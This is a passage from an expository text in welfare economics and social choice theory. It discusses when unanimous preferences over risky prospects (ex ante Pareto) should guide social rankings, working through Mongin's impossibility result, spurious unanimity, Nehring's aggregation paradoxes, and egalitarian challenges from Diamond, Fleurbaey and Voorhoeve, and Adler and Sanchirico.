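We can turn a numerical example from Mongin and Pivato into a story. Ann and Bob could dig a channel between their gardens. In a wet summer it would give Ann a utility of 20 and Bob −10, and in a dry summer these would be swapped. Without the channel, both get 0. Ann thinks a wet summer has probability 0.6, and Bob thinks it has probability 0.4. Ann's expected utility from the channel is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, and so is Bob's, because he gives probability 0.6 to a dry summer, which would suit him. Now suppose the channel is badly built, so that whoever loses from it loses 25 instead of 10.

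| | Ann and Bob, wet summer | Ann and Bob, dry summer | Sum in either summer | Each person expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good channel | 20, −10 | −10, 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Bad channel | 20, −25 | −25, 20 | −5 | 2 |

Both people still want the bad channel, since each expects a gain of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2. But if we can compare their utilities and weight them equally, the channel does more harm than good whatever the weather, because one person gains 20 and the other loses 25. Ex ante Pareto nevertheless requires society to dig it.

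Ann and Bob disagree about the weather and about which weather would make the channel worthwhile, and these disagreements cancel out. We can see this by comparing the channel with one that runs the other way, so that Ann gains in dry summers and Bob in wet ones. Each person's expected advantage from the original channel over the reversed one is the difference between their probabilities of a wet and a dry summer, multiplied by the difference between their utilities from the original channel in those summers. This is 0.2 × 30 = 6 for Ann and (−0.2) × (−30) = 6 for Bob.

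A fair coin toss for a banana also leaves one person disappointed, but both people's expectations can be correct. Ann and Bob can't both be right about the channel, because each expects 8 from the good channel, or 16 in total, and it yields a total of 10 in every state. They expect a total of 4 from the bad channel, and it yields −5.

Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms, any difference in two people's probabilities, however small, produces infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity, provided the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose Ann gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3 and Bob gives it 0.2. Now consider the event that either it rains, or it stays dry and a die roll shows 1 or 2. Ann gives this event a probability of 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 0.53, and Bob gives it 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.47. So Ann thinks the event is more likely than not, and Bob thinks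 the opposite. If an arrangement produces Ann's preferred outcome when the event happens and Bob's when it doesn't, both will prefer that arrangement to its reverse.

### Why the weighted sum breaks down

In 1995 Mongin proved that Harsanyi's theorem becomes an impossibility theorem when people's beliefs differ. Suppose Ann, Bob and society all satisfy Savage's axioms, so each has a utility function for outcomes and a probability for every event. Suppose also that Ann and Bob agree about at least one pair of outcomes, so their tastes aren't exactly opposite. If society satisfies strong Pareto, Ann and Bob must have the same probabilities or the same utility function. If society satisfies only weak Pareto, a form of dictatorship is also possible, in which society adopts one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

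The proof starts like Harsanyi's, which used coins whose probabilities everyone accepts. Ann and Bob disagree about the weather, but Savage's axioms make events so finely divisible that the two must give some of them the same probability, and the proof can use these events in place of coins. Pareto indifference then makes society's expected utility a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities.

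Let x be the outcome in a wet summer and y the outcome in a dry one. Write A and B for Ann's and Bob's utility functions, a and b for their weights, Z for society's utility function and q for society's probability of a wet summer. Apart from a constant, the weighted sum says that

qZ(x) + (1 − q)Z(y) = 0.6aA(x) + 0.4aA(y) + 0.4bB(x) + 0.6bB(y).

The two sides must be equal for every choice of x and y. Varying only x shows that Z must be proportional to 0.6aA + 0.4bB, again apart from a constant. Varying only y shows that Z must be proportional to 0.4aA + 0.6bB. If a and b are equal, Ann's utility would have to count 1.5 times as much as Bob's in a wet summer, and his would have to count 1.5 times as much as hers in a dry one. But society has only one utility function for both kinds of summer. Changing a and b doesn't help, because it multiplies the ratio of Ann's influence to Bob's by the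 same number in both states.

The four terms reduce to two in some special cases. If one of the weights is 0, society copies the other person. If Ann and Bob both give a wet summer probability p, society can use p as well, and the equation becomes Z = aA + bB, which is Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they instead have the same utility function, society can adopt it and set q to the weighted average of their probabilities, which is called linear pooling. With equal weights, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 pool to 0.5. Both people can count only in these last two cases, where they disagree about probabilities or utilities but not both.

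With more than two people, some cases are mixed. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same tastes but give a wet summer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while Carol has different tastes and gives it 0.5. If Ann and Bob have equal weights, their pooled probability is also 0.5, so society can use it for everyone and add up the utilities. But if Carol changes her probability to 0.55, Ann must have three times Bob's weight to make their pooled probability match. Carol's opinion about the weather then determines how much Ann's interests matter relative to Bob's. If Carol's probability is 0.7, no positive weights for Ann and Bob can produce a match.

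Several writers had found versions of this conflict before Mongin. Ross Starr in 1973 and Peter Hammond in 1981 found it in models of economies. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser asked how a group could combine its members' beliefs and values separately, and derived an impossibility from conditions like Arrow's, including a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish gave a two-person version in 1989, in a simpler framework than Savage's. Mongin and Pivato consider the weighted sum the key step in Mongin's version, because both the impossibility and its exceptions follow from the same equation.

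### Weakening expected utility

According to Mongin, most writers respond to the theorem by keeping expected utility for society and giving up the Pareto condition. Someone who values unanimity could keep the Pareto condition instead. Expected utility is demanding, and it isn't obvious that a society must follow it, so perhaps society could accept a weaker principle such as statewise dominance.

The bad channel shows why this doesn't work. If society gives Ann and Bob equal weights when it ranks sure outcomes, it prefers no channel to the channel's result in either a wet or a dry summer. It must then prefer no channel overall by statewise dominance, but must prefer the channel by ex ante Pareto. This argument uses no social probabilities and doesn't assume that society maximizes expected utility over prospects.

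Unequal weights don't remove the conflict. If Ann counts twice as much as Bob, we can halve her stakes, so that she gains 10 in a wet summer and loses 12.5 in a dry one. She expects a gain of 1 and Bob still expects 2, but the weighted total is −5 in both states. Whenever two people's probabilities differ, we can find stakes like these for any positive weights, as long as the available outcomes are varied enough. In effect, Ann and Bob make a bet at odds that both find attractive, but the winner's weighted gain is smaller than the loser's weighted loss.

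Statewise dominance and ex ante Pareto can also conflict when people have the same beliefs but do not maximize expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob both consider the weather too unpredictable for a single probability. They treat every probability of a wet summer from 0.1 to 0.9 as possible, and judge each option by its lowest expected utility within that range. For the good channel, Ann's lowest value is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10 = −7, and Bob's is also −7, at a probability of 0.9. So both prefer no channel, although the good channel raises total utility by 10 whatever the weather. Ex ante Pareto therefore favors no channel and statewise dominance favors the good channel, the reverse of the earlier conflict.

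Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves that this problem is general. His theorem covers a large class of preferences that satisfy statewise dominance and follow expected utility when probabilities are known, but may depart from it when they aren't. The class includes the cautious rule that Ann and Bob use and several other well-known models of choice without clear probabilities. Suppose that everyone, including society, has preferences of this kind, and that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. If society satisfies strong Pareto, all individuals must then maximize expected utility with the same probabilities.

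We can see why these conditions force additivity by using a table with people in the rows, states in the columns, and each person's utility in each state as the entries. Strong Pareto lets society evaluate each row first, as that person would, and then combine the results. Statewise dominance lets it evaluate each column first, as a sure outcome, and then combine those. Zuber uses the fact that both procedures must give the same ranking. If the entries vary enough, only sums have this property, and a sum across states with fixed weights amounts to expected utility.

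In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2019) assume even less about individuals. They require society to satisfy the strong Pareto condition for prospects and to rank final outcomes the same way in every state. If the set of prospects is rich enough, these requirements imply that all individuals maximize expected utility with the same probabilities. Society therefore can't meet both requirements when people's beliefs differ, however cautious or bold those people are about uncertainty.

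A society that insists on respecting unanimity could stop ranking outcomes the same way in every state. The simplest rule of this kind adds up everyone's expected utility, using each person's own probabilities. The bad channel scores 2 + 2 = 4 under this rule, so the society digs it. Ann's utility then counts for 0.6 and Bob's for 0.4 in a wet summer, and the weights are reversed in a dry one. If the summer is wet and there is relief money to share, the rule favors Ann because she thought a wet summer was likely.

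Mongin and Pivato mention the possible defense that people who forecast correctly probably also prepared well and may deserve a reward. But people who forecast badly are probably less prepared and may need more help. It also seems odd for the division of relief money to depend on who was right about the weather. If always respecting unanimous preferences between prospects requires this, it seems better to give up the full ex ante condition.

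### Whether the agreement gives society a reason

The impossibility theorems show that several requirements conflict, but they don't show which one to reject. Mongin therefore also offers a direct argument against the Pareto condition, which doesn't depend on how society should deal with uncertainty. It rests on three claims about an observer who ranks options for society:

- The observer needs a reason to rank the unanimously preferred option higher.
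- The fact that people prefer an option isn't in itself such a reason.
- The observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, and may not add reasons of her own.

The observer's reasons must therefore come from the reasons people have. When these conflict, as they do in L, she needs a principle for deciding between them. The Pareto condition doesn't supply one, and the last claim prevents her from bringing one in. So the agreement doesn't commit her to supporting or opposing the bridge. Mongin accepts that she may still support it because she finds one group's reasons convincing, but then the agreement plays no part in her decision.

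Mongin's claim that preferences are not themselves reasons is the easiest to dispute. If we respect people's preferences because the decision belongs to them, their agreement is a reason, whatever led them to it. The claim is more plausible if we respect their preferences because we care about their well-being. Their preferences are then only evidence of what is good for them, and that evidence is weak if the preferences depend on forecasts that contradict each other.

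The argument also depends on what counts as the same reason. Ann and Bob could both say they want the channel because it will probably benefit them, which sounds like a shared reason. Mongin acknowledges this difficulty and uses decision theory to settle it. In expected utility theory, only probabilities and utilities can justify a preference between prospects, so these are the reasons to compare.

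But if people had to assign exactly the same probabilities, almost every agreement would count as spurious. If Ann gives a wet summer a probability of 0.6, Carol gives it 0.7 and both would benefit from the channel in a wet summer, it would be strange to disregard their agreement over a difference of 0.1. A usable test has to check for opposite rankings, where one person thinks a wet summer more likely than a dry one and the other thinks the reverse. Mongin's tentative proposal for repairing the Pareto condition requires people to agree on which events are more likely.

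Knowing that an agreement is spurious also doesn't tell us whether the plan is bad. Ann and Bob disagree in the same way about both channels. Yet an observer who gives their utilities equal weight should favor the good channel whatever she believes about the weather, because it adds 10 to the total either way. By the same reasoning, she should oppose the bad one. She reaches both judgments by comparing gains and losses, which Mongin doesn't allow a purely Paretian observer to do.

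Another way to separate the channels is to ask whether any single probability would make both people expect to gain. If a wet summer has probability p, Ann's expected gain from the good channel is 30p − 10 and Bob's is 20 − 30p, so both expect to gain for any p between 1/3 and 2/3. With the bad channel, Ann expects to gain only if p is above 5/9 and Bob only if p is below 4/9, so no shared probability would make both expect to gain. This test doesn't require comparing Ann's utility with Bob's, and some of the weaker conditions for prospects use it.

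So Mongin's argument seems right about what an observer who cares about well-being can learn from the agreement. She can't treat a preference for either channel as two independent pieces of evidence that the channel is a good idea. But she has more information than he allows, and spuriousness alone isn't a reason to reject a plan.

### Trades and bets

The best case for respecting agreement based on conflicting beliefs comes from ordinary trades and bets. An investor sells shares because she thinks the price will fall, and the buyer wants them because he thinks it will rise. Two people at the racetrack bet on different horses. Neither pair would trade or bet if they held the same beliefs and had no other motive, but few people think anyone should stop them.

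Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, distinguishes two defenses of the Pareto condition in such cases. The pluralist defense is that rational people can disagree even when they know each other's opinions, so a difference in beliefs doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake. The liberal defense is that even if someone has made a mistake, people have a right to make mistakes in matters that concern their own interests.

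Both defenses oppose paternalism. Suppose a planner pools two people's probabilities, calculates that one of them will probably lose money on their bet, and cancels it. Both know about her calculation and reject its result, so she is imposing a belief that neither holds. If rational people can reasonably disagree, it isn't clear what entitles her to do this.

The pluralist defense is less helpful for the bad channel. The planner can object to that plan without saying who is wrong about the weather or adopting any probability of her own. Even if both forecasts are reasonable, no single probability would make both people expect to gain, and with equal weights the plan reduces total utility in every state. A pluralist can reply that nobody has a neutral position from which to evaluate the two forecasts together. But the planner has to choose for Ann and Bob together, and the loss in total utility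 doesn't depend on either forecast.

The liberal defense still applies, since Ann and Bob may be entitled to spoil their own gardens, but it shows only that society should let them dig the channel. As with the contract between Prude and Lewd, society can permit a choice without ranking its result higher. Mongin and Pivato discuss a more extreme example from the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler. Two people agree to fight a duel, presumably because each expects to win and wants to be the survivor. Ex ante Pareto ranks the duel above peace if nobody else's preferences count against it. Even a liberal who would legalize duels doesn't have to say that they make society better off.

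The distinction between permitting and ranking matters less when the choice is private and the stakes are moderate. A marketplace designer can let people trade without examining their reasons, but someone designing a rule to choose public projects can't avoid ranking the results. The bridge also differs from a bet because each group hopes for a future that the other will have to live in. The modernizers want to end a way of life that the traditionalists value, so the right to make one's own mistakes doesn't cover the modernizers' preference.

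Many trades also have a justification that doesn't depend on conflicting beliefs. Suppose a farmer sells her wheat to a merchant before the harvest at a fixed price. She expects the market price to fall and he expects it to rise, but she also can't afford a bad year, whereas he can spread his risks over many farms. If they both used a probability between their own, the sale might still benefit both. In that case, their disagreement makes the trade more attractive but isn't the only reason for it. A rule that rejected every agreement between people with conflicting beliefs would prevent many useful trades like this.

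### Voting on reasons instead of conclusions

Agreement for conflicting reasons can also cause trouble when nobody states a probability. Suppose three inspectors have to decide whether to close a theater. They agree that a gas leak, a cracked beam or faulty wiring would each justify closing it. Each is convinced that the theater has a different one of these faults and rejects the other two.

| | Gas leak | Cracked beam | Faulty wiring | Close the theater? |
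|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inspector 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inspector 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority on each fault | No | No | No | No |

All three inspectors want to close the theater. But if they vote on each fault and then apply the agreed standard, a majority rejects each fault, so the theater stays open. Nehring begins with the reverse case, in which three judges may award damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each judge denies a different point and would therefore refuse damages. But a majority accepts each point, so the panel awards damages that no judge thinks are due.

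These particular conflicts are easy to prevent by changing the number of votes required. The inspectors could accept a fault whenever at least a third of them believe in it. If everyone thinks the theater has at least one of three faults, at least a third of them must believe in the same one. Likewise, the judges could accept a point only if more than two thirds of them support it.

For more complicated decisions, Nehring shows that no adjustment of this kind works. Suppose a committee hires anyone who meets at least two of four criteria, and treats members and criteria alike. It has to avoid two kinds of mistake:

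- Every member might think that a candidate meets exactly one criterion, with half of them choosing the first criterion and half the second. If half the votes were enough to accept a criterion, the committee would accept both and hire someone whom every member would reject. It must therefore require more than half the votes.
- Every member might think that a candidate meets the first criterion and one other, with a third of them choosing each of the remaining three. If a third of the votes were not enough, the committee would accept only the first criterion and reject someone whom every member would hire. It must therefore accept a criterion with a third of the votes.

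No threshold satisfies both demands. Nehring proves that giving different criteria different thresholds, or giving members unequal influence, doesn't help either. Suppose there are at least four criteria and the standard requires meeting more than one but not all of them. Then every rule that decides each criterion separately must sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict, unless one member decides everything. Nehring assumes that the rule follows unanimous opinion on each criterion and that extra support never counts against a criterion. The result extends to any standard with at least five criteria, provided that meeting more criteria never hurts and no single criterion is necessary or sufficient.

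A group can avoid the conflict by deciding the criteria together. One rule that Nehring discusses selects a consistent set of findings whose least popular finding has as much support as possible. This rule never overturns a unanimous verdict, but it makes findings depend on each other in strange ways. In an example with seven judges, two change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, and this causes the panel to change its finding on negligence too, although no judge has changed their opinion about negligence. A court that has to explain its findings would struggle to justify this.

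It isn't obvious in these cases whether the vote on reasons or the unanimous verdict is mistaken. In the theater case, the vote on reasons seems to be. If we treat the share of inspectors who believe in a fault as its probability, and assume that the faults are independent, the chance that the theater has at least one is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, which supports the unanimous decision to close it. The majority votes go wrong because they rule out each fault entirely, even though each has a one-in-three chance of being real. On the same assumptions, the chance that all three of the judges' points are true is (2/3)³, or about 30%, which supports their unanimous refusal to award damages.

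Using probabilities doesn't always support the unanimous verdict, though. In another of Nehring's examples, two people share the profits of an investment equally. It pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and otherwise pays nothing. One investor gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. So each thinks the investment has a 9% chance of success, which is below the 10% it needs to break even. But if we average their probabilities for each event, we get 0.5 and 0.5, which makes the chance of success 25%, well above the break-even point.

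Nehring argues that the right decision depends on whose interests are at stake. If the two people are investing their own money, which he calls a case of shared self-interest, they should decline, because both expect to lose and either defense of the Pareto condition supports declining. If they are trustees managing a child's money, the case is one of shared responsibility. Their own preferences then have no independent weight, and they have no right to make mistakes at the child's expense. Their opinions matter only as information about the two events. Nehring therefore thinks the group may rely on its pooled probabilities and invest, even though both trustees would vote against it. He assumes that each trustee already knows the other's opinions, so neither is holding back private information.

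A trustee who was solely responsible should follow her own estimate and decline, but the two acting together should invest, even though neither has learned anything new. Nehring himself finds this consequence somewhat paradoxical. He suggests that a group that takes responsibility for a decision may become an agent in its own right, with beliefs that differ from those of its members.

The distinction between self-interest and responsibility is useful, but whether the trustees should invest still depends on how we combine their probabilities. If we take the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of the average, each event gets a probability of 0.3, and the chance of success is again 9%. This method treats the trustees equally too, although Nehring notes that it treats an event differently from its failure to occur. He also shows that no method that treats people equally and pools the probabilities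 of each event separately can respect unanimous verdicts in every decision of this kind. A designer who uses pooled probabilities to overrule a unanimous verdict therefore has to explain why that pooling method deserves more trust than the verdict.

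## Checking how chances and outcomes are shared

A plan may look unfair even when everyone accepts the same probabilities, understands their own interests and prefers that plan. It may leave one person far behind another, or give one of them no chance at all. Some such objections count against the Pareto condition and others against expected utility for society, so a designer who confuses them may give up the wrong assumption. We assume here that utilities are comparable between people, since otherwise we could not tell who is worse off.

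### Equality that benefits nobody

The simplest conflict between unanimity and equality involves no risk. Suppose Ann has a utility of 9 and Bob has 4, and burning down Ann's greenhouse would lower her utility to 4 without affecting Bob's. Strong Pareto requires society to prefer the original situation, even though the fire would make the two equal. Weak Pareto doesn't apply directly, because Bob is indifferent. But by Kaplow and Shavell's argument about a small gift to everyone, a continuous social ranking that satisfies weak Pareto can't place the equal outcome strictly higher.

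Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for egalitarians rather than for the Pareto condition. According to the leveling-down objection, which Derek Parfit made famous, anyone who values equality in itself must say that burning the greenhouse makes things better in at least one way, and many people find that absurd. An egalitarian can accept the implication and add that Ann's loss matters more. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico 2006) describes such a policymaker, who cares about inequality but would not be satisfied if everyone were equally wretched.

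We can calculate how much concern for equality the Pareto condition allows. Suppose society ranks outcomes by the sum of two people's utilities minus k times the gap between them. A gain of 1 for the better-off person raises the sum by 1 and widens the gap by 1, so the score rises by 1 − k. Strong Pareto therefore holds as long as k is at least 0 and below 1. At k = 1 the score depends only on the lower utility, so strong Pareto fails, and above 1 weak Pareto fails too.

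At k = 0.5 the rule ranks outcomes by three quarters of the lower utility plus a quarter of the higher one. Mongin and Pivato derive this formula from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It gives 5.25 to (9, 4) and 4 to (4, 4), so it favors keeping the greenhouse. But it ranks (6, 6) above (10, 4), even though (6, 6) has the smaller total. Adding the square roots of utilities also favors keeping the greenhouse, by 5 to 4, and gives extra weight to gains for the badly off. An egalitarian who accepts strong Pareto when outcomes are certain thus gives up very little besides leveling down.

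### A fair chance at a prize

In 1967 Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's theorem with an example. Society has one indivisible prize, worth a utility of 1 to whoever gets it. It can give the prize to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide whether she or another person gets it.

| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
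| Toss a coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With equal weights, the sum is 1 in both rows, so Harsanyi's society is indifferent. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives Bob "a fair shake".

Ann prefers to get the prize outright and Bob prefers the toss, so no form of the Pareto condition applies. Diamond was arguing against expected utility for society. If society treats the two people alike, Ann winning is as good as Bob winning, and by independence any lottery between the two is just as good. Diamond accepted this reasoning for a person choosing for herself but rejected it for society, because he thought the way society reaches a result could also matter. Mongin and Pivato mention a similar example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright.

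Replacing expected utility with statewise dominance doesn't accommodate Diamond's preference. Suppose we add 0.01 to what Ann and Bob each get from the outright gift. The result, (1.01, 0.01), is better than the result of the toss in both states, so statewise dominance favors the improved gift. But if Diamond's preference for the toss over the original gift is more than very slight, he will still prefer the toss.

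The example therefore divides egalitarians as well. Ex ante egalitarians calculate each person's expected utility and then judge how equal these are. Ex post egalitarians first judge how equal the final outcomes are in each state, and then take the probabilities into account.

### Harsanyi's answers to Diamond

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that whoever decides for society should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else, including expected utility. Sen objected that this assumes the point in dispute, because Diamond's example tests whether those standards suit society.

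Harsanyi also replied that a "great lottery of life" has already settled who is Ann and who is Bob. If we count this lottery, Bob had the same chance as Ann of being the person who gets the prize, and tossing a coin adds nothing.

Mongin and Pivato think work by Simon Grant and colleagues can answer this. Grant's group distinguishes lotteries over who one will be from lotteries over what will happen to a given person. Harsanyi's impartial observer has a half chance of the prize under both of Diamond's options. With the outright gift, she gets it if she turns out to be Ann. With the toss, she gets it if the coin favors whoever she turns out to be. If she prefers the second kind of risk, she can rank options by summing a concave function, such as the square root, of each person's expected utility. The gift then scores 1 and the toss about 1.41. It is also hard to see how an imaginary lottery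 before birth answers Bob's complaint that he never had a real chance.

The more serious difficulty for Diamond is that fair treatment does not always coincide with equal expected utilities. Adler and Sanchirico adapt two of Broome's examples to show this. In one, a fair coin has already picked Ann, and society can give her the prize or toss again. The expected utilities are the same as in Diamond's table, but tossing again is no fairer than giving her the prize, and someone who always preferred to toss would never award it.

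In the other example, society can give the prize either to the shorter of two people or to whoever has less Jewish ancestry. Anyone can see who is shorter, but until society researches their family trees, both people are equally likely to have less Jewish ancestry. The second policy therefore equalizes expected utilities, but nobody would call it fairer.

Adler and Sanchirico conclude that a concern for fair process depends on facts that utilities leave out. Broome would include these facts in the description of the outcomes. Bob losing after a fair toss is then a different and better outcome than Bob losing without one, so society can prefer the toss and still obey expected utility. But independence excludes very little if a designer may redescribe outcomes whenever the axiom seems to fail, so the designer should say in advance which features of the process count.

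### A rule that favors equal chances

The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal took Diamond's side in 1992. They kept ex ante Pareto, and expected utility for individuals, but dropped independence for society. They put two weaker assumptions in its place:

- If society is indifferent between two lotteries but some people prefer one and some the other, society prefers any random mixture of the two.
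- If two lotteries are equally good, a mixture with three quarters of the first and one quarter of the second is as good as the reverse, and likewise for other proportions.

As Mongin and Pivato explain, social utility must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. If A and B are Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, it has the form αA + βB + γA² + δB² + εAB. The constants must ensure that social utility rises with both A and B and that mixing two equally good lotteries never lowers it.

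For utilities of zero or more, A + B + AB is a simple example. Giving the prize to Ann scores 1 and tossing a coin for it scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the toss ranks higher, as Diamond wanted. But the rule breaks independence. Giving the prize to Ann and giving it to Bob both score 1. If each option is mixed with a half chance that Ann gets the prize, the first still scores 1 but the second scores 1.25.

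The rule depends only on expected utilities and increases with each of them, so it satisfies ex ante Pareto but does not account for how unequal outcomes will be after the coin toss. Fleurbaey (2009) illustrates this in *Assessing risky social situations* with a change in climate that will either help the high latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse.

Suppose two regions each have a utility of 5 in the present climate. With the change, one will have 10.1 and the other 0.1, and each region is equally likely to be the one that gains. The quadratic rule gives the present climate a score of 35 and either scenario a score of only 11.21. But each region's expected utility under the change is 5.1, and the rule gives the gamble between the two scenarios a score of 36.21. It therefore recommends the change, even though whichever scenario occurs will score far below the present climate.

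Epstein and Segal have an answer to Broome's repeated coin toss. Society can calculate expected utilities once, at the relevant time, so it has no reason to toss again after the first toss. This works for the prize, but the relevant time isn't always clear. If a child is born poor through bad luck, we could calculate her prospects before or after her birth, and choosing the earlier time brings back Harsanyi's lottery of life.

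### When everyone wants the more unequal gamble

To challenge ex ante Pareto, we need a gamble that everyone prefers even though it always leads to a more unequal outcome. The coin toss for a banana was one such case, but it was a problem for a rule that ranks outcomes only by the lower utility. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which the planner has a milder concern for equality and adds up the square roots of utilities.

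| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Each person expects | Sum of square roots, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gamble | (9, 81) | (81, 9) | 45 | 12 |
| Narrow gamble | (25, 64) | (64, 25) | 44.5 | 13 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the wide gamble, so weak ex ante Pareto requires the planner to prefer it too. But she prefers the narrow gamble's result whichever way the coin lands, so statewise dominance requires her to prefer the narrow gamble. She must give up her ranking of outcomes, statewise dominance or weak ex ante Pareto. Dropping independence for society doesn't resolve the conflict, because the argument doesn't use it.

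Unlike the agreement to dig the badly built channel, this agreement doesn't rest on conflicting forecasts, so the planner can't object that somebody has misjudged the odds. Adler and Sanchirico show that any planner who cares about equality in final outcomes will sometimes violate ex ante Pareto, so the conflict doesn't depend on using square roots.

### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that an egalitarian should give up ex ante Pareto in these cases. They begin with the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that the expected harms, such as distress from follow-up tests, slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But screening would have greatly helped the few women with undetected cancer, who would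 otherwise end up among the worst off.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment, at a utility of 0.8 each. The second gives one child perfect sight, at 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one who gets perfect sight, so each has an expected utility of 0.825 with the second medicine, and ex ante Pareto favors it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would do badly, she would rightly choose the first.

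Teresa might defend the risky medicine by saying that a guardian who cared only about Bill and knew what she knows would have chosen it for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a better guardian would know more. If Bill's guardian approved of a medicine only because he didn't know that it would fail Bill, Teresa couldn't use his approval to justify it. If she could find out which child it would fail, and doing so had no downside, she would have to find out.

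In the actual case she can't find out. But she can work out that fully informed guardians would disagree, and that she would side with the unlucky child's guardian, whichever child that was. She therefore already knows which medicine she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say she should choose it now. In effect, they defend statewise dominance, the principle that if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every state that might obtain, you should rank them that way before you know the state.

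The principle does not apply when only one person is at risk. If Adam alone is ill, the risky medicine is better for him in one state and worse in the other, so Teresa can't tell what she would choose with full information. The same is true if both children will do well or badly together. The argument therefore counts against ex ante Pareto only when the risk creates inequality between people.

It can also accommodate Diamond's concern. If having had a fair chance matters in itself, Teresa should include it in the outcomes. She then compares two considerably impaired children with one sighted child and one severely impaired child who had an equal chance of a cure. If that chance reduces the unfairness enough, she might choose the risky medicine after all.

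This argument doesn't count against utilitarianism, because a utilitarian would choose the unequal result even with full information, by 1.65 to 1.6. Many people who give priority to the worse off would also choose it. Adding the square roots of the two utilities favors the unequal result, as does multiplying the utilities, by 0.65 to 0.64. The Gini rule favors the equal result, by 0.8 to about 0.74. For people who already agree with Teresa, the argument shows which condition to give up, but it doesn't show that they should agree with her.

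If Adam and Bill were adults, they would ask for the risky medicine, and one might think that Teresa should respect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that following an imperfectly informed preference promotes autonomy. Their first reply isn't very convincing, since nobody has full information about the future and we still respect a patient's decision to have risky surgery. They also argue that autonomy covers only choices people have a right to make, and that the medicine belongs to Teresa. This reply is better, but it doesn't apply to Ann and Bob when they decide what to do with land they own.

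Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that someone whom both patients have asked to serve their expected interests may have good reason to do what both prefer. The Task Force's members are partly in this position, so they shouldn't advise a woman to have a test that is a bad bet for her. But as public officials, they also have to consider how health is distributed. They might move money from services that help every woman a little into equipment that gives fewer false alarms, until screening was a good bet for each woman. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that preventing many early deaths could justify this transfer, even if it slightly worsened every woman's overall prospects.

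### Public risks that strike a few people

Suppose everyone in a town of 100 people has a utility of 100, and an epidemic will reduce one person's utility to 0. Nobody knows who it will be, so each person expects to lose 1. A vaccine would protect everyone but lower each person's utility by 1.5. All 100 people would rather take the risk, since their expected utility is 99 without the vaccine and 98.5 with it, so ex ante Pareto requires society to forgo the vaccine. But a planner who adds the square roots of final utilities gets 990 without the vaccine and about 992 with it, so she prefers the vaccine. She would accept a loss of up to 1.99 per person to protect everyone, almost twice the loss that anyone in the town would accept.

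Adler and Sanchirico would side with the planner. They want policymakers to judge how equal final outcomes are, including when spending on protection against terrorism, epidemics and other dangers that threaten many people but badly harm few. They also ask whether residents' agreement to live near a toxic waste site in return for compensation settles the matter. Someone who looks only at expected utilities will probably say that it does.

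Adler and Sanchirico's main argument concerns Savage's sure-thing principle, which plays the role of independence for prospects. Under this principle, if two options are equally good in some state, neither the probability of that state nor how good they are in it should affect which option is better. Ex ante egalitarians usually accept the principle for individuals, because they use expected utilities, but reject it for society. Adler and Sanchirico ask what justifies the difference.

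One possible answer is that society should do whatever self-interested people would agree to before knowing how lucky they would be. But leading philosophers of hypothetical agreement, such as John Rawls and Tim Scanlon, don't base their theories on individual well-being in this way. They also use the agreement to choose general rules once, not to settle each decision as it arises. A government that equalized expected utilities at every decision would keep changing its plans as it learned who was lucky, just as it would keep tossing the coin for Diamond's prize.

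This is a good argument against ex ante egalitarianism but not against utilitarianism, because a utilitarian both respects the town's unanimous choice and obeys the sure-thing principle. The case for the planner also depends on whether the victim can be compensated. If the other 99 people could each give the victim 1 and fully make up for the harm, everyone would end up with 99, and even the planner would skip the vaccine. The conflict is hardest to avoid when no payment can make up for the loss, as when the victim dies.

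### How we describe the people

To apply ex ante Pareto, a planner has to work out each person's expected utility. The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that a person's expected utility can depend on how the planner refers to them. The puzzle comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks could believe that Hesperus was in the sky without believing that Phosphorus was, although both names refer to Venus.

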